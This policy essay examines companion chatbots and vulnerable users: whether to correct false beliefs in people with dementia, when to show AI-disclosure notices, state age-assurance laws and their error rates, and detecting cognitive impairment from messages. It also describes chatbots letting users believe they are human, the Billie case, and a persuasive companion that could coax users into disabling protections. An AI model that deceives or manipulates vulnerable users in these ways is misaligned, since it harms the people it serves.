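The case for leaving a false belief alone is that the person is happy and the truth may only upset them. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy and found them divided. One compared a robotic pet to a child's toy car and thought the person's comfort mattered most. Another, a self-described "unbelievably honest doctor", worried that using robots meant deceiving people.

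A comforting belief can also become distressing. One of the Irish care workers feared that a resident who thought the cat was alive would start to worry because it never ate or drank. The woman who kept getting up for milk was already worrying about this.

Staff can sometimes avoid both lying to a person with dementia and correcting them. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* gives the example of Sam, an 85-year-old with dementia, who asks his AI assistant when his mother, who died decades ago, is coming to visit. The guidance treats deception as a last resort, after avoiding the question or changing the subject, so the assistant might ask Sam what his mother was like. This works less well when a user asks a chatbot whether it is real, because an evasive answer leaves the user's mistaken belief in place, and the user may be about to act on it.

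Correcting someone may also cause distress that outlasts their memory of the correction. In a 2014 study, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to people with Alzheimer's disease. The participants' feelings persisted even though they remembered little about the clips. A lonely user who learns that a companion is a machine might likewise forget the fact but stay sad. Affection for a chatbot might also outlast the user's memory of the conversations that produced it. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with chatbots.

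Most people say they would not want to be deceived. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 US adults, with an average age of 64, how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. About 69% were uncomfortable, including 44% who were very uncomfortable. The 201 respondents who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest. But none of the sample was known to have dementia, and some respondents said they couldn't predict how they would feel. In written comments, 16 people said they would have no opinion or wouldn't care.

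People caring for someone in distress may see it differently. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers, and concluded that the interviewees tended to overlook deception. One professional recalled getting a call at work because her mother, who had dementia, was raging in the background. She couldn't leave, and would have been glad to send a robot that spoke in her voice. A care professional in *Caring over computing* said ChatGPT felt like personal contact, and saw no problem with a lonely person using it that way.

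These are mostly the views of carers and healthy adults, and there seems to be very little evidence on whether people with dementia themselves want to be corrected. One solution is to ask them early, while they can still weigh the question. Most of the professionals in the 2019 study favoured such advance instructions for assistive technology. Some added that staff should later watch for signs of distress and treat them as withdrawal of consent.

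Scholars disagree about how much authority an earlier choice should have. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern their care even if they now seem content with something else. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give priority to the person's present experience. A man who once insisted on the truth should therefore hear it on Dworkin's view, even if he is happy with an imaginary girlfriend, whereas on Dresser's view carers would have a reason to leave him alone unless the belief was harming him.

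Even if a nurse may sometimes go along with a resident's false belief, it doesn't follow that a chatbot operator may encourage one. A nurse knows the resident, can see whether the belief is still a comfort, and can intervene if it puts the resident at risk. The operator usually sees only the conversation, and Portacolone and colleagues point out that companies profit from keeping users emotionally attached. The case for correcting a false belief is also much stronger when the user is about to travel or send money because of it than when he is stroking a toy cat he thinks is real.

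### One notice at the start, or another every three hours

Suppose a user understands a notice and remembers it for ten minutes. If the notice appears only at the start of a two-hour conversation, he remembers it for 8% of the conversation. In a much longer conversation, he remembers it for about 6% of the time if it is repeated every three hours (10 ÷ 180), and 17% if it is repeated hourly. The ten minutes are hypothetical, and someone with mild cognitive impairment might remember a notice all day, while someone with severe dementia might not understand it at all.

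New York's once-a-day opening notice works poorly for people whose confusion fluctuates. A woman who reads it at breakfast, when her thinking is clearest, may see neither the notice nor a reminder if she uses the chatbot again for an hour that evening.

Repetition can teach some people with dementia a fact, but not at intervals like these. In a technique called spaced retrieval, a therapist asks the person to recall the fact after a short delay, corrects any mistake at once, and gradually lengthens the delay. The NAO robot in the table used this technique to train memory, but showed no cognitive advantage over usual care. A chatbot could try something similar by asking users whether they are talking to a person or a computer program, then correcting wrong answers. That might irritate or upset them, and they could learn the right answer without understanding what it implies.

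Reminders are most likely to help people who can understand a notice but soon forget it. However, each reminder may be news to them, so those who thought they had found a friend could be disappointed repeatedly. A label that stays on the screen is gentler and covers the hours between reminders, but it does little for someone who can't read it or doesn't see how it affects his plans.

For a user with a poor memory, the best time for a notice is probably just before a risky decision. If he asks for an address or starts to send money, the chatbot could tell him, aloud and in plain words, that it is a computer program and that there is nobody to visit or pay. But if he has put the phone away and is packing for a visit, someone else will need to remind him.

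## Can companies tell which users need more than a notice?

To give extra protection only to the users who need it, an operator must first identify them. If it can't, it must either leave some vulnerable users with an ordinary notice or restrict the chatbot for adults who use it safely. Software can estimate a user's age, and researchers have measured how often its estimates are wrong. Cognitive impairment is much harder to detect, and a mistake about it can do more damage.

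### State rules on checking age

According to Tobey and colleagues, most state companion laws add protections for minors only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. California, Colorado and New York will require age assurance (any method of estimating or verifying a user's age). Georgia will too, but only in proportion to the risk that a minor could reach sexually explicit features.

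Under the text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy, a California operator can either determine its users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong expect app operators to rely largely on an age signal from the device's operating system, which another California law requires to collect the user's age at account setup. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range wherever that person uses the application. It therefore can't treat a teenager as an adult on its website after learning the user's age range from its app.

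The operating system's age signal saves people from showing identification to every app. But it depends on the age someone entered at setup, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult. The signal may also be missing if someone only opens the chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", and the attorney general is due to finish defining that standard by the end of 2026. Under the proposed regulations, operators could rely on facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proofs of age, but not the user's own word. California would therefore accept a stated age in an app if the operating system passed it on, but not in a browser.

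The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the state's attorney general proposed in August, would bar operators from relying only on a user's stated age or accepting only government identification as proof of age. Operators would have to reassess their age estimates when new evidence arrived, including from conversations. An operator could violate the rules by ignoring a user who said they were a minor, kept discussing high-school situations or consistently described themselves as the child in exchanges with a parent. However, the draft sets no maximum error rate and requires only accuracy in line with the industry's standard, which may not be high.

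New York's design law for minors, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), requires operators to give the restricted version to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The law adopts the age-check methods in the state's social media rules, but those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, 24 days after the law does. During those 24 days, operators must follow temporary requirements, such as offering more than one age-check method.

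New York's social media rules set the clearest accuracy standards of the three states. According to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, a method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, 2% of those aged 14 or 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds.

Those limits leave out inconclusive results. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* explains that New York lets an operator presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. A method could therefore meet the limits even if it often gave no answer for teenagers, who would then get the adult version. Colorado's draft would not let an operator treat a user as an adult based on an inconclusive result.

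### How accurate age checks are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from a photo of a face. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 results, the best algorithm for South Asian women and girls was off by 2.5 years on average. With errors of that size, software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

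Companies can reduce the number of minors who pass by accepting only people who look at least 25. At that threshold, the best algorithm in May had a false positive rate of 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But most people aged 18 to 24, and some who are older, will have to prove their age another way.

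A chatbot operator can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system in January. The system uses the age of the account, the times of day a person is active, the topics they discuss and the age they give. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reported that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would affect about 12 million of them.

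New York's limits would average 5.6% for a group with equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17 ((1 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 15) ÷ 5). The reported rate is about twice that, although OpenAI may have improved the system since.

After ChatGPT's teen version launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Colorado's draft lists this kind of statement as a sign that operators should act on. Common Sense Media found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not effectively identify teenagers either.

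TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were mistakenly put in teen mode and worried about what they would have to reveal to get out. The restrictions are fairly mild. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the chatbot must not call itself a friend or suggest it has feelings, and that it reminds users more often to take a break. But an adult who wants the restrictions removed has to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

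### Privacy and free speech

OpenAI called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought the compromise worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Showing ID to use a chatbot compromises privacy more than showing it to buy alcohol, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and an identity check could attach a legal name to all of it. New York's law requires operators to delete the information they collect for a check immediately afterwards, with exceptions for other legal duties. That reduces the risk if operators comply, but users cannot easily tell whether they have.

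New York sets no limit on how many adults a method may mistake for minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that this encourages companies to choose methods that wrongly turn adults away. Companies must offer an appeal, but appealing takes effort and may require adults to provide more personal information.

Age checks also restrict adults' access to lawful speech. The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would also have required adults to pass an age check. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny because states may keep such material from minors and the burden on adults was incidental.

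That precedent helps a state defend age checks for sexually explicit chat. It is less useful for defending a law that makes adults prove their age before a chatbot may offer them an opinion or remember yesterday's conversation. Minors have a First Amendment right to most speech that isn't sexual, as the Court confirmed in the video game case, so a state can't assume the same reasoning applies.

### Why there is no similar check for cognitive impairment

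No document shows whether someone can follow a conversation on a given day, whereas a date of birth never changes and governments keep a record of it. Many people with dementia have no diagnosis, and Bue was still waiting for a screening appointment when he began chatting with Billie. Age signals don't identify older people, who are more likely to have dementia. California's top bracket is 18 and over, and Colorado's draft splits adults into groups only at age 25.

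Colorado's draft would require notices to be understandable "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the recipient. That could cover dementia, but the provision doesn't explain how an operator would learn that a user has it.

Software can find signs of dementia in speech, at least under controlled conditions. In the ADReSS Challenge, a 2020 research competition, teams analyzed recordings of 156 people describing the same picture. Half had Alzheimer's disease, and the other half were people of similar age and sex without it. One of the best entries, by Yuan and colleagues, used both words and pauses to correctly classify 43 of the 48 speakers reserved for testing, or 90%. With so few speakers, its true accuracy on people like these could be from about 78% to 95%.

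*Estimation of the Cognitive Functioning of the Elderly by AI Agents* (Igarashi, Iijima and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to detect impairment from conversations with a robot and from commands to voice assistants. A Japanese telephone service assesses callers from 20 seconds of speech. Another Japanese system had a robot talk with older people living alone, and messaged their relatives if it detected possible signs of dementia. Igarashi and colleagues call that system effective, but relatives would also need to know how often it raises a false alarm.

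In their own experiment with 34 older people, a standard cognitive test caused significantly more mental strain than ordinary conversation with either a person or an AI. This supports using conversation instead of a formal test, but the experiment didn't compare how accurately the methods detected impairment.

A method that is accurate in a clinic may be less accurate on a chatbot. The people in the ADReSS Challenge all did the same task aloud, whereas chatbot users type about anything they like. Typed messages lack the pauses of speech, and autocorrect hides spelling mistakes. A user may also write oddly because they are tired, drunk, playing a character or using a second language.

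Healthy people also write differently to chatbots. Igarashi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hill and colleagues, which found that people sent shorter messages with a less varied vocabulary to chatbots than to other people. A detector that treated short, simple sentences as a sign of impairment could therefore flag healthy users.

Operators have one advantage over clinics in that they may hold months of a user's messages and could compare the latest with the earliest. That might reveal a decline, but not in someone who was already impaired when they opened the account. It would have been little use with Bue, whose conversation with Billie was short. Igarashi and colleagues cite a study in which even nursing-home carers did not accurately judge the cognitive abilities of residents they looked after every day.

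### What happens when few users are impaired

Half the speakers in the ADReSS Challenge had Alzheimer's disease, but a much smaller share of a general chatbot's users probably have it. Even if the detector worked as well on those users as it did in the clinic, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 (2%) are cognitively impaired, and that a detector flags 80% of the impaired users and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 1,600 people, miss 400 and wrongly flag 4,900 (0.05 × 98,000). Only about 25% of the 6,500 people flagged would be impaired.

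The table compares this example with two others. In one, the operator makes the detector more cautious. In the other, the original detector runs on a service for very old people, a quarter of whom are impaired. All the rates are hypothetical.

| Per 100,000 users | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% impaired, original detector | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
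| 2% impaired, cautious detector (catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 800 | 1,200 | 490 | 62% |
| 25% impaired, original detector | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 84% |

Detecting vulnerable users is hard to justify when the response is mild enough to give to everyone, such as a clearer notice. The notice would do the 4,900 wrongly flagged users little harm, but the operator would have analysed 100,000 people's private messages for signs of illness and still missed 400 of the 2,000 users it was looking for. Showing everyone the notice would reach all 2,000 without analysing any messages.

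Alerting a relative is much more serious. With the original detector, three out of four alerts would concern someone who wasn't impaired. A son who received one might question his mother's ability to manage her money, and she might learn from him that an app had flagged her for possible dementia. Igarashi and colleagues list loss of standing and depression among the risks of detecting impairment early. Early detection can also give someone time to choose who should act for them later. The cautious detector would send far fewer false alerts, but it would miss 1,200 of the 2,000 impaired users.

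Running the detector repeatedly would wrongly flag more users. If it flagged 5% of unimpaired users each month, with errors independent from month to month, 46% of those users would receive at least one false flag within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people again, so fewer users would be affected, but those people would look increasingly like confirmed cases.

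The same detector is more reliable in a service for very old people, where 84% of the users it flags would be impaired. It might be useful to companies that make AI companions for care homes. But staff there can assess residents in person, and the companies could build the protections in for every user.

### Settings that users or families choose

An operator can let people ask for more protection instead of guessing who needs it. A user with early dementia could request larger notices, spoken reminders or a chatbot that never pretends to be human. The operator wouldn't have to analyze users secretly, and users could decide how much to reveal. Following the model of California's age signal, a phone could pass on a request for simple notices to every app, without stating a diagnosis or making the user find the setting each time.

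However, few people may use the setting. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Adults with dementia who don't recognise their impairment may be even harder to reach. A daughter could turn the setting on for her father, but if he still has decision-making capacity, she would be restricting his account against his will or without his knowledge. An abusive partner could also use the setting to restrict someone's account.

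### Triggers in the conversation

An operator can also respond to what a user says, whoever the user is. Someone who plans to visit the chatbot is either mistaken or playing a game. A plain notice then would briefly interrupt a game, but it could stop a dangerous journey. It would also protect healthy adults who make the same mistake, whom a dementia detector would correctly not flag.

Bue's messages contained several possible triggers, such as his questions about whether Billie was real and where she lived. An operator could have responded to any of these without inferring a diagnosis from his vocabulary.

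Triggers still require software to examine private messages. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that detecting suicidal thoughts may lead operators to process and keep sensitive mental health information. An operator could limit this by responding within the conversation and keeping no record that the trigger fired. It can't do this if it alerts someone else, which could also endanger users in unsafe homes and lose users' trust.

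Software can also miss a trigger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT's teen version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. Parent alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A system that depended on such a history would probably have missed Bue. A plan to visit may be easier to recognise than despair, but a user might not tell the chatbot about it.

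### Protective defaults for everyone

In its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group, proposed that social media platforms turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for everyone, and check age only when a user asks to turn them on. This would protect children while checking fewer people's ages. A chatbot operator could treat simulated romance or long-term memory the same way, so users who never wanted these features would not have to prove anything.

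Age checks work less well for adults with cognitive impairment, who can pass them as easily as any other adult. A protective default setting helps these users only until they change it, and a persuasive companion chatbot might encourage them to do so. A setting they can't change would be safer, but it would also restrict every healthy adult.

Whether a fixed rule is worthwhile depends on how much the other users lose. If 2% of users benefit, each of them must gain more than 49 times what each other user loses (98 ÷ 2) for the rule to do more good than harm. A rule against giving out a false home address could easily meet that standard, since most people would lose nothing. A two-hour daily limit would be less likely to meet it, because it could take away many healthy people's company for the evening.
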